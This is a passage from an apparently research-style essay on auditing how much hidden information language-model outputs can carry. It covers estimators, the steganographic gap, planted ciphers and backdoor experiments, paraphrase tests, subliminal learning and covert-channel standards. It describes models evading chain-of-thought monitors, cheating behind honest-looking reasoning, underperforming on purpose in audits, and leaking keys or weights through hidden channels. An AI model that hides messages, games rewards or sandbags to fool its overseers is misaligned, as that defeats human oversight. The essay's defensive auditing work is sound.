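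When mutual information is high, the error also depends on details unrelated to the payload. With a true value of 128 nats, MINDE estimated about 100 when the numbers followed a bell curve. It estimated only about 50 after the same numbers were rescaled to be evenly spread, which doesn't change the mutual information. An auditor therefore can't use an estimator's error on one kind of data to correct its results on another.

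Rare payloads cause a different problem, which the benchmark represents with a channel that usually sends a fixed symbol. If a sender hides 128 bits in one answer out of a thousand, the mutual information is about 0.13 bits per answer, but a sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no payload.

Abdelaleem and colleagues found that neural estimators can be trusted only when the shared information comes from a few underlying variables. They generated pairs of 500-number lists that shared 4 bits of information. With 10 underlying variables, 256 pairs were enough to recover the 4 bits almost exactly. With 100 variables, the estimators found only part of the information even with about 100,000 pairs. With 500 variables, the estimate was unreliable at every sample size they tried, because each variable contributed only 0.008 bits, too little to detect. A payload spread thinly over hundreds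 of word choices may be just as hard to measure.

Their procedure includes a check for such failures. The auditor splits the sample into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimates the mutual information from each part. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, the auditor extends the line to zero parts to get the value for an unlimited sample, with an error margin. If the trend curves, the auditor reports that no estimate is possible. In a test on 16,384 pairs of noisy digit images that share only their label, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3.

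Gritsai and colleagues instead trained a network on 625,000 synthetic datasets to output the mutual information directly. In their tests it needed about half as many samples as the next best method, but it has no theoretical guarantees. Its estimate is in effect an average over the training distributions that could have produced the data, so it may be badly wrong if none of those distributions resembles the sender's code.

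### Encrypted payloads

Estimators that learn from samples do worst when the sender encrypts the payload before hiding it. Suppose the sender uses the same secret key in every trial, and each text contains a complete encrypted 128-bit payload. Because the key is fixed, each text corresponds to only one payload, and the true mutual information is 128 bits per text. To detect this information, a critic must distinguish true pairs of texts and payloads from shuffled ones. A good cipher makes that practically impossible without the key, even given many messages alongside their encrypted forms. The critic therefore gives both kinds of pair the same score, and MINE and InfoNCE return roughly zero.

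The other methods fail for the same reason. Conditioning on the payload doesn't help a language model predict an encrypted text or a diffusion model restore it. Similar payloads produce unrelated texts, so KSG finds no pattern among neighbours. The estimate would stay at zero if the sample were split or the payloads shuffled, so the wrong answer would pass the usual checks.

More samples would not help either. In principle, a few pairs of text and payload are enough to find a 128-bit key by trying every key until one recovers each payload from its text. But no computer can try 2¹²⁸ keys, so the estimator cannot use the information that the texts carry.

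People who test ciphers hope for an estimate near zero. *Cryptanalysis via Machine Learning Based Information Theoretic Metrics* (2025) uses neural estimation to measure the mutual information between messages and their encrypted forms. A clearly positive result would expose a weakness. *Image selective encryption analysis using mutual information in CNN based embedding space* (2025) applies MINE to partly encrypted images, which may retain visible structure that a network can find. A result near zero shows that one particular network found no dependence, which is weak evidence about what a receiver with the key could recover.

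An auditor who obtains the key can solve this problem by decrypting the payloads before running the estimator. If the model does the encryption, the auditor can plant messages and compare p(y|m) with q(y) without breaking the cipher, because a payload that affects the text must change the model's probabilities. If the key is in altered sampling software that the auditor cannot inspect, the entropy ceiling still applies.

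## Testing whether hidden content is being used

An auditor can test whether anyone is using hidden content by comparing what different readers do after seeing the text. The entropy ceiling can't show whether anyone has hidden anything, and the size of a payload doesn't show how much it matters. A provider could hide a long identifying watermark in every answer without affecting anyone's decisions, while an AI agent might use a single hidden bit to decide whether to sabotage a program.

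### What a limited reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced predictive V-information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. This is the measure used earlier for a reader who can't do a long multiplication. V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader, and usable information is how much seeing a text lowers the best average surprisal the reader can achieve when predicting the payload. V must include methods that ignore the text, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

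Encryption can make the two quantities differ. A reader with the key can use all 128 bits of the encrypted payload in the previous section, but anyone else can use practically none of them.

Decrypting a message creates usable information, even though no processing of a text can increase its mutual information with the payload. If an auditor finds no usable information, that result applies only to one set of methods. A reader who adds a single processing step may be able to extract the entire payload.

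Usable information has the advantage that an auditor can estimate it from samples with a guarantee. Suppose every method in V gives log-probabilities between −B and B. According to Xu and colleagues, the estimate from N samples is then within

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true value, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. R measures how well the methods in V can fit pure noise. If no method ever gives a payload a probability below one in a thousand, the second term is 0.65 bits for 10,000 samples at 99% confidence. R is small for simple methods, but for a large neural network it may be so large that the guarantee means little.

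This doesn't contradict McAllester and Stratos's limit on certifying mutual information, because usable information can exceed mutual information. For example, a sender might expand a 32-bit seed into a 128-bit payload. A reader who can't recognise the pattern starts with 128 bits of surprisal, so a text that reveals the payload gives that reader 128 usable bits, even though the mutual information is only 32 bits.

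*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single texts, whose value can be negative. If a reader gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 without the text and 1/8 with it, the surprisal rises from 1 bit to 3 bits. The text's value to that reader is −2 bits, so the reader would have done better to ignore it.

### The steganographic gap

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* uses the difference between two readers to detect hidden messages. The auditor chooses a task with known answers, such as a set of mathematics questions, and a way to score responses. One reader is the suspected receiver. The other, called the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the task with and without the text:

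gain = best average score with the text − best average score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain.

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each answer 50% of the questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 60%. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the sentinel gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel's gain was 75% smaller than the receiver's.

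The gap has the same units as the score, so here it is in points of accuracy, which have no general conversion to bits. On a yes-or-no question, one hidden bit can raise a receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100%, and a thousand more bits would not raise it further. The gap would be in bits if the readers gave probabilities and the auditor scored them by surprisal. The researchers chose accuracy because comparing log-probabilities between different models is unreliable.

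The auditor needs no sample of innocent text for comparison, so the method can work even when a payload leaves the distribution of texts unchanged. It is closely related to Cachin's measure of concealment. If the task is to say whether a text carries a payload, and the receiver can always tell, the normalised gap is 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of texts with and without a payload. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of texts. A divergence of 0.1 bits on Cachin's measure, which is hard to detect, implies a normalised gap of at least 0.81.

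### Experiments with planted codes

Current models have only limited ability to hide their reasoning, so the researchers planted codes to test the measure. In each experiment, the same model wrote the text and served as the receiver.

The first test used ordinary reasoning that Qwen2.5-14B had written about mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and sequences of coin flips. The receiver read the original, while the sentinel read a version with a varying share of the words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the sentinel was also Qwen2.5-14B, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them. This confirms that the measure responds to the strength of a code, but the test didn't require the receiver to decode anything.

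In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in ordinary words. Another learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A third used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reader gained from the receiver's reasoning. The values marked "about" follow from the other published figures.

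| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | none | 52 | about 4 | 0.92 |
| four | two | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| two | none | 50 | about 15 | 0.70 |
| two | four | 50 | 48 | about 0.04 |

The sentinel lacked two codewords in each of the second and third rows, but the gaps were very different. A reader who knows "Sun" and "Moon" can perhaps work out what "East" and "West" mean. An auditor therefore has to measure what a sentinel can read, not just count the codewords it lacks.

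The 52-point gains slightly overstate the gap. Someone who always gives the more common of two answers is right at least half the time, so a text can add at most 50 points to the best score possible without it. The models must have scored slightly below their best without the text. The gap is defined using each reader's best possible score, but an experiment measures only the scores that its prompts produce.

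The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model had to solve a programming problem and insert a backdoor that a secret input would activate. The readers then tried to recover the secret input from the reasoning, and the researchers excluded cases where it appeared openly. As the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000, the gap grew for every sentinel they tried.

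Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the receiver's family can partly decode its cipher, or that the newer models have stricter safeguards. If the newer models sometimes refused to look for the secret, their gaps would overstate how well the cipher hid it.

A fourth experiment used a code that anyone could read. Qwen2.5-7B summarised loan applications, then used its own summaries to decide whether to approve each loan. In the training data, the correct decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones, while a fair rule based on income and expenses was right only 70% of the time. The researchers rewarded the model for writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. Its decisions were about 90% accurate, so the summaries carried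 information about nationality.

The untrained version of the model, acting as the sentinel, could use the summaries equally well, and both readers made the correct decision 88% of the time. Neither gained anything from the summary when asked for the applicant's nationality. There was no positive gap on either task, because any capable reader can pick up the tone of a summary.

The result may depend on how long training continued. Farquhar and colleagues, who designed the loan task in 2025, found that their model first used tone in this way. After much more training, it switched to a private code that did produce a positive gap.

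### How the gap can mislead

On the loan decision, the normalised gap was −1.00. The receiver gained 11 points from the summary, which implies the sentinel gained 22. Since both ended at 88%, the receiver must have started at about 77% and the sentinel at about 66%. The gap was negative because the sentinel started lower, not because it understood the summary better. A weaker sentinel also produced negative gaps in the Rot13 experiment when few words were enciphered, because it had more to learn from readable reasoning.

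This effect can hide a real code. Suppose the text raises a receiver's accuracy from 70% to 90% and a weaker sentinel's from 50% to 75%. The gap between their gains is 20 − 25 = −5 points, even if the receiver used a hidden message that the sentinel missed. An auditor should therefore report all four scores along with the gap.

A sentinel that is worse at reading ordinary text can cause the opposite error, a positive gap when there is no code. Testing several sentinels helps distinguish a weak sentinel from a real code, because a gap that persists with very capable sentinels is better evidence of a code. Giving the sentinel more time to reason also helps. When the researchers made sentinels reason for longer about the coin-flip texts, the sentinels recovered the codewords more often and the gap shrank.

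The result also depends on the task. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so the researchers spelled out the numbers for their main test. When they kept the numbers as digits, the gap for answering mathematics questions stayed near zero, because the sentinel could still follow the calculations. They also inserted phrases such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some texts, and the gap for finding those texts rose sharply as they enciphered more words.

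*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* proves that for any finite list of tasks, some payload gives a gap of zero on every listed task and a positive gap on another task, so no finite list can detect every payload. The payload in the proof is an encrypted random bit unrelated to the listed tasks. This is less worrying if the list covers the harms the auditor cares about, since that payload can't help with any of them.

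A related theorem shows that a payload can be useless in the audit but useful in deployment, even for the same task. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and the sender knows a random bit W that the receiver has only in deployment. The sender encrypts a message that says whether the answer matches W. In the audit, "match" and "no match" are equally likely whatever the answer is, so even a receiver with the key learns nothing about the answer from the message. In deployment, the receiver knows W and can work out the answer. W could be the state of a website or whether the model believes it is under test.

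To use the method, the auditor must be able to intercept the text, show it to both readers, and let them respond without real consequences. The hidden content must also affect behaviour during the test. If it contains instructions for next month, the measured gap will be zero.

A receiver that knows about the test could also hide its advantage by deliberately underperforming. To do this convincingly, it would have to match the sentinel's score, which is harder if the auditor keeps the sentinel's identity secret or uses several sentinels.

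### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic has used a different test to look for hidden reasoning that a model picked up during reinforcement learning. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model (the model before reinforcement learning), one on the originals and the other on the paraphrases. If the original wording carried hidden steps that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

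The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, so Roger concluded that hidden reasoning did not play a significant role in the model's performance there. He tested 1,500 answers. If about 90% of each copy's answers were correct, chance could produce a difference of about 2 points, so the test could not have detected a smaller effect.

Models trained on empty reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the model needed the content of the reasoning and not just space to compute. Removing 5% of the words at random reduced accuracy slightly, and removing 20% reduced it much more. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the words were removed from the originals or the paraphrases. The word-removal results are weak evidence about whether the model uses hidden content, because a base model also has difficulty imitating badly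 damaged text.

Paraphrasing the reasoning as the model writes it can distract the model, although this approach would seem simpler. In an exploratory trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* reports that Anthropic later used the same kind of test on Claude Opus 4.6, citing the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026). As of April 2026, no other frontier developer had publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out hidden reasoning.

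A small difference between the two copies can be falsely reassuring if the paraphrases still contain the code. The paper that introduced the steganographic gap tests this risk with six ways of hiding an applicant's nationality in a loan summary. It trains Qwen3-30B-A3B to write summaries with each code and to make decisions from them, then paraphrases 1,000 summaries per code. It uses a mild paraphrasing prompt adapted from Roger's and a strong one with instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows how often the trained reader still made the correct decision.

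| How the summary encodes nationality | Original | Mild paraphrase | Strong paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| capitals or lower case in headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| numbered or bulleted lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| neutral summary or sceptical risk memo | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

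The mild paraphrase fully removed only one code. The last two codes, which rely on the meaning of the text as Shportko's colours did, survived almost intact. The 38% in the third row doesn't show that the code was gone, because a reader who reversed every decision would have been right 62% of the time.

These results weaken the case for the paraphrasing step, but the researchers did not train base models on the paraphrases. They also introduced the codes through explicit examples, and codes that emerge during reinforcement learning may be less regular and easier to disrupt. Roger's conclusion mainly concerned codes in wording and formatting. A code in the meaning of mathematical reasoning would have less capacity, though the choice of approach to try first could carry a signal.

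Partial removal can also make the measured difference understate the hidden content's contribution. If the paraphrase destroys only a fifth of the content, and accuracy falls in proportion, the content could contribute up to five times the measured difference, or 5 points for a difference of 1 point.

The copy trained on the originals might also fail to learn the code, and both copies would then do equally badly. An auditor can check this by comparing that copy's accuracy with that of the model that wrote the reasoning. If the two are similar, the copy has probably learned whatever the original model needed. But hidden reasoning could have helped the original model discover good methods during training, and these methods might work without the code once they are written out. The test also would not detect a hidden message unrelated to solving mathematics problems.

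A large difference can be a false alarm, because paraphrasing may remove legitimate content or produce a style that is harder to learn. In the loan experiments, a language model judged that the strong paraphrase had damaged the content of 16% of summaries. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". On summaries with no code, the strong paraphrase lowered decision accuracy from 69% to 66%.

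Roger's published examples contain similar damage. After correctly finding that the cosecant of 330° is −2, the original model wrote "Actually, hang on" and checked its work. The paraphrase instead falsely says "This is wrong". The model trained on such paraphrases still did well, which makes the small difference more impressive, but a larger difference would have been hard to interpret.

The researchers also compared the trained reader's accuracy with that of a sentinel trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries. The reader was more accurate for all six codes, by 27 to 52 points. The largest difference, for capitals in headings, was partly an artefact, because the encoded summaries were longer and more hesitant than the sentinel's training summaries, and the sentinel accepted almost every application. When the researchers had the sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy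 rose from 48% to 65%, which reduces the difference to about 35 points.

### How much the answer depends on the reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can predict the model's behaviour only if the two are related. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure this relation as I(O;Z|X), the mutual information between the reasoning Z and the final output O given the prompt X. Let A be the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If A depends only on the prompt and output, the information divides into

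I(O;Z|X) = I(A;Z|X) + I(O;Z|A,X).

The first term on the right is the information the reasoning gives about the property, and the second is the information it gives about everything else in the output. The reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(A;Z|X)), where I is measured in nats. An improvement of 20 percentage points therefore requires at least 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits.

Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor only if the mutual information between the reasoning and the output is positive, but positive mutual information doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will help. For example, the reasoning might determine the names of a program's variables and reveal nothing about whether the program cheats.

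Real monitors can also fail to extract information that is present. Anwar and colleagues define the information gap as the average divergence between the model's actual output distribution, given its reasoning, and the distribution the monitor expects. A private code makes this gap large. The gap is zero for a monitor that uses the model's own probabilities, so a model may be the best monitor of its own hidden reasoning, provided it cooperates.

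To estimate the mutual information, the researchers sample 16 pieces of reasoning for each prompt. They compare the probability of an output oᵢ after its own reasoning zᵢ with its average probability after all 16:

Îᵢ = log₂ p(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log₂ [ (1/16) Σₖ p(oᵢ | zₖ, x) ].

If the probability is 0.8 after the output's own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other 15, the average is 0.2375 and the estimate is 1.75 bits. As with InfoNCE, the number of samples limits the estimate, here to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The researchers then divide the estimate by the length of the output.

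They tracked this estimate while training models on tasks that could be solved by cheating. On mathematics problems and on translating theorems into the Lean proof language, models learned to write honest-looking reasoning and then cheat in the answer, even without a penalty for suspicious reasoning. The estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together, and penalising suspicious reasoning lowered both further.

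Adding a reward for high mutual information kept monitors accurate and reduced cheating, but the mutual information estimate became a poorer guide to monitor accuracy. On a programming task, the average correlation between the estimate and accuracy during training was 0.84 when the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning, and 0.19 when they also rewarded mutual information. On the Lean task, the correlation was close to zero in every case.

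The estimate is even less informative about hidden reasoning, because it uses the model's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. Without a reward for mutual information, the model left steps out of its reasoning. The monitor rejected nearly all of this reasoning, although about 60% of the answers were correct. The estimate was lower than in ordinary training.

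With the added reward, the five runs had three outcomes. One model ended up writing clear reasoning that didn't fool the monitor. Three left out steps and included errors that looked deliberate, which they ignored in their answers. The last wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow, and it had by far the highest estimate of mutual information. Its answers therefore depended on the unreadable text, but its accuracy on the equations collapsed, so the text was not a working code for solving them.

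A low estimate can therefore be a sign that the reasoning has little to do with the answer, while a high one can come from either clear or hidden reasoning. The researchers suggest calculating the estimate again with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, because another model could not use a private code. The difference between the two estimates would be a steganographic gap in bits. But each estimate can be too low, so the difference would be neither an upper nor a lower bound.

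### Readers with the same starting point

Sometimes only a model that began training with the same weights as the sender can use the hidden content. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the sequences. The copy then answered "owl" to more than 60% of questions about its favourite animal, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

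Models that started from different weights did not reliably pick up the preference, and neither did a model that only read the sequences in its prompt. An auditor who measured the steganographic gap by prompting both readers would therefore miss the effect. To detect it, the auditor has to train both readers on the sequences and compare how their behaviour changes. In the owl experiment, the copy gained about 48 points, while a sentinel with different starting weights should gain almost nothing.

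Cloud and colleagues proved why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start with weights θ, and suppose the teacher takes a small training step a, which gives it the new trait. The student then takes a small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some unrelated input. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJa. Its inner product with the teacher's step is

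aᵀJᵀJa = |Ja|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and generally moves partly along it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, J is different for the two models and the argument fails.

The same effect occurred in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to copy three of the teacher's outputs that were unrelated to digits. It then recognised more than half of real digits correctly, provided it had started from the same initial weights as the teacher.

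The payload in these experiments can be tiny. If the teacher's favourite is one of 16 equally likely animals, the sequences need to convey only 4 bits in total, or 0.0004 bits per sequence. No ceiling based on entropy would rule out such a payload, and it can be sent unintentionally. Cloud and colleagues also transferred harmful tendencies through filtered numbers, so a low rate doesn't make a channel harmless.

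In the paraphrase-and-train test, the base model is a suitable reader for this kind of signal because the model under test was trained from it. But Roger measured only mathematical accuracy, which would not reveal a transferred preference. An auditor could train the same two copies and also compare their preferences and behavior.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues later traced much of the transfer to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually did too. An auditor should therefore train on the exact data under suspicion, because even a lightly edited copy may no longer have the effect.

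## Whether capacity estimates could become a routine audit metric

Security evaluations have required developers to quantify hidden channels before. The US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983 and adopted them, with a few changes, as a standard in 1985. To earn one of the higher ratings, a developer had to search the system for covert channels, through which one program can pass information to another against the system's security policy. The developer also had to determine each channel's maximum rate in bits per second, which the criteria call its bandwidth.

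### Thresholds in bits per second

One section of the criteria, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three thresholds and a reason for each.

| Maximum rate | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| above 100 bits per second | too high for a secure system | many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| below 1 bit per second | acceptable in most settings | removing slow channels can be very costly |
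| above 0.1 bits per second | the system should be able to record the channel's use, where possible | administrators can then detect and correct serious leaks |

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how to determine the rate of a covert channel. One example is in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix that kept a table of files in use. A sender could transmit a bit by either filling the table, so that the receiver's next attempt to open a file failed, or leaving a space, so that it succeeded. On an IBM PS/2, sending one bit took 18, 18.2, 18.4 or 30 milliseconds, depending on the bit and on whether the table was already full. The average is 21.15 milliseconds per bit, which gives a rate of 47.28 bits per second.

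A sender can do slightly better by using the 30-millisecond step less often. The number of different messages that fit into t milliseconds grows like x^t, where x is the largest solution of

(1 − x^(−18)) (1 − x^(−18.2)) = x^(−48.4).

The exponents are the times for keeping the table full, keeping a space in it, and emptying a space and refilling it. The capacity is 1,000 log₂ x = 47.63 bits per second.

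Gligor's two results for a slower channel, which used directories, can't both be right. The simple average is 0.572 bits per second, but the calculated capacity is only 0.512, and no sender can exceed the capacity. Solving the same kind of equation with the printed timings gives more than 0.7. Gligor wanted measurements to be repeatable so that independent evaluators could check them, and those evaluators might have caught an error like this.

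Evaluators were supposed to estimate a channel's maximum rate before any defence, assuming ideal conditions for the sender. Other programs running on the machine could cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but evaluators had to ignore this slowdown because nobody could guarantee that those programs would be running. Developers also had to specify the machine's configuration, since even the amount of memory affected the timings. If they added delays or noise to slow a channel down, they had to measure its rate again to show that the defence worked.

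Gligor acknowledged that no specific policy justified the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and argued that the right limit depends on what a system protects. If a system holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about two million bits, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak up to 18 images an hour. Gligor considered this negligible because it is less than 0.2% of the collection. Another system might generate 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

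### Short messages

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, went further in *Covert Channels* and argued that no limit on capacity alone can make a system secure. They described a channel that sends its first bit in one clock tick, its second in two, its third in four, and its n-th in 2^(n−1). The average rate approaches zero as the message gets longer, so the capacity is exactly zero, but the channel still delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. A channel that sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

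"Covert Channels - Here to Stay?" (1994) proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which specifies how short a message can be and still matter, and how quickly and accurately it would have to arrive. The paper did not suggest values, because these depend on how sensitive the information is.

The same objection applies to an average in bits per answer. Suppose a sender wants to leak a 128-bit key in ten answers, and the ceiling is 10 bits per answer, or 100 bits in total. If the ceiling limits only the average, the sender could transmit the whole key about 78% of the time and nothing otherwise. Fano's inequality allows a success rate of up to (100 + 1)/128 = 79%.

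A ceiling that holds for every answer gives far more protection. If the sender has at most 2¹⁰ choices in each answer, ten answers allow at most 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A receiver then has at most a 2^(−28) chance, or about one in 270 million, of recovering a random 128-bit key. An auditor worried about short secrets should therefore report the largest value for any answer as well as the average.

### What developers and standards bodies report now

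The old requirement survives in the current catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an online copy of the relevant entry, calls for organisations to identify potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. But the entry is not in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, the sets of controls that organisations start from. In a January outline of controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed to assume that organisations have already implemented the moderate baseline, which doesn't include any covert-channel analysis.

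The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a newer standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, limits the total flow of data instead of the hidden part. Its control *Prevent Exfiltration* calls for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the area where a model's weights are stored. The cap limits theft of the weights even if the theft goes unnoticed, provided the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The control also recommends monitoring for steganography.

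The standard's *Threat Model* leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later revisions, and its *Open Questions* still include what the caps should be. A capacity ceiling could help set them. A 500-token answer has about 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits at eight bits each. If its entropy ceiling is 300 bits, an attacker who has to keep to the model's ordinary distribution can use less than a fiftieth of those bits.

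Anthropic has published evaluations of hidden communication, but apparently none that estimate capacity in bits. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) has sections on steganography, collusion and reasoning that people can't read. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview covers secret keeping and deliberate underperformance. A blog post, *Steganography and the Internal Monologue*, reports that paraphrasing Mythos Preview's reasoning did not lower the model's performance. UK AISI treats upper bounds on hidden information as an open research problem.

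Outside groups have also begun to review such evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 poses little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, its unredacted risk report and other materials. A reviewer with similar access could check a capacity estimate.

Some researchers already use bits as the unit for judging defences. The monitor that Metere designed for AI agents gives each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. It estimates how many bits each message could hide. For example, a string of n characters in base64, a common way of writing data as text, counts as up to 6n bits. Once the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks suspicious messages. This budget is probably the closest modern equivalent of the 1985 thresholds.

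Metere tested the monitor with 15 ways of hiding data in text, images and sound, and reports zero remaining capacity for every channel that the monitor can destroy without ruining the output. A method outside those 15 might still get data through. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes measuring collusion between agents in bits per round, but has so far published only placeholder results.

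### An invented audit

The following audit is invented, but its figures are plausible for a current chat model. The auditor gives the model 1,000 general instructions and samples 500-token answers at a temperature of 1. The provider has recorded the seeds. The model itself hides the planted messages, and another copy of it tries to read them.

| Measurement | Result per answer | What the auditor may say |
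|---|---|---|
| Entropy ceiling | 300 bits | On prompts like these, a sender who keeps to the ordinary distribution of answers can't average more than 300 bits. |
| Replay ceiling | 10 bits | A tampered server can't average more than 10 bits if it returns only tokens that the replay accepts. |
| Demonstrated rate | 5 bits | The model can hide at least 5 bits from its ordinary readers. |
| Demonstrated rate after paraphrasing | 1 bit | Paraphrasing removes about 80% of what this sender and receiver can pass. |
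| Steganographic gap | indistinguishable from zero | On the tasks tested, there is no sign that the receiver gains more from the text than a comparable reader does. |

The auditor can't quote the 10 bits as a limit for the whole system, because a replay doesn't catch payloads that the model itself produces. The limit for those is still 300 bits. A rate of 20 bits for the planted messages would not have contradicted the replay ceiling.

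More than 1 bit can survive paraphrasing. An encoding that puts the payload in the meaning of the answer, as Shportko's colour code did, might lose much less of it.

The zero gap is stronger evidence if the test is larger. Suppose each of the four scores behind the gap comes from 400 independent yes-or-no questions, and the readers get about half of them right. Each score then has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which gives the gap a standard error of 5 points. The 95% interval is about ±10 points, so the auditor could miss a 10-point gain that the receiver got from hidden content. On evenly balanced questions, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% takes only 1 − h(0.6) ≈ 0.03 bits per answer.

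The next table shows how many answers a sender would need at each of the four rates.

| Hidden bits per answer | Answers for a 128-bit key | Answers for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 27 billion |
| 10 | 13 | 800 billion |
| 5 | 26 | 1.6 trillion |
| 1 | 128 | 8 trillion |

Whether these rates are acceptable depends on the deployment, as Gligor argued about operating systems. Suppose a company's coding agent writes 1,000 answers a day and has access to a 128-bit key that the company replaces daily. At 1 bit per answer, the key could leak in about three hours. To keep the total below 128 bits a day, the rate would have to stay below 0.128 bits per answer. None of the audit's results shows that it does, so the company should keep the key where the agent can't read it.

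The same agent would take about 73,000 years to leak a terabyte of weights, even at 300 bits per answer. At that rate, a public service that writes a billion answers a day could leak a terabyte in 27 days, so its provider has good reason to record seeds. If replaying answers with those seeds limited the leak to 10 bits per answer, a tampered server would need more than two years.

### The case for a routine figure

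Ceilings take little work to calculate because the auditor needs only the model's token probabilities on a sample of answers. If the provider has recorded the seeds, the auditor can calculate both ceilings from the same pass through the model. Testing with planted messages takes more work, but an auditor can automate that too.

Regular estimates would also show changes between releases. When Roger and Greenblatt measured Llama 2's answers, the standard deviation of entropy across answers was about 540 bits. With a similar spread and 1,000 prompts for each of two releases, a difference in average entropy of more than about 47 bits, or 6% of the average they measured, would be statistically significant. Using the same prompts for both releases would probably make smaller differences detectable.

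An unexpected rise would help the auditor decide what to investigate, though it would not prove that a model had learned to hide messages. If the demonstrated rate doubled while the ceiling stayed the same, the auditor would know that the model had become better at using its existing capacity.

The strongest argument for routine capacity tests is that they can reveal defences that don't work in practice. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid messages in the choice of synonyms and had software rewrite the text. Rewriting every answer prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages. Rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive detector gave better protection, but the system then changed 35 of 104 innocent answers.

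An audit that tested only the rewriting software would have rated the defence nearly perfect. The developer should measure the rate with the whole system running as it does for users, just as the 1980s rules required a new measurement after each fix.

### Objections and replies

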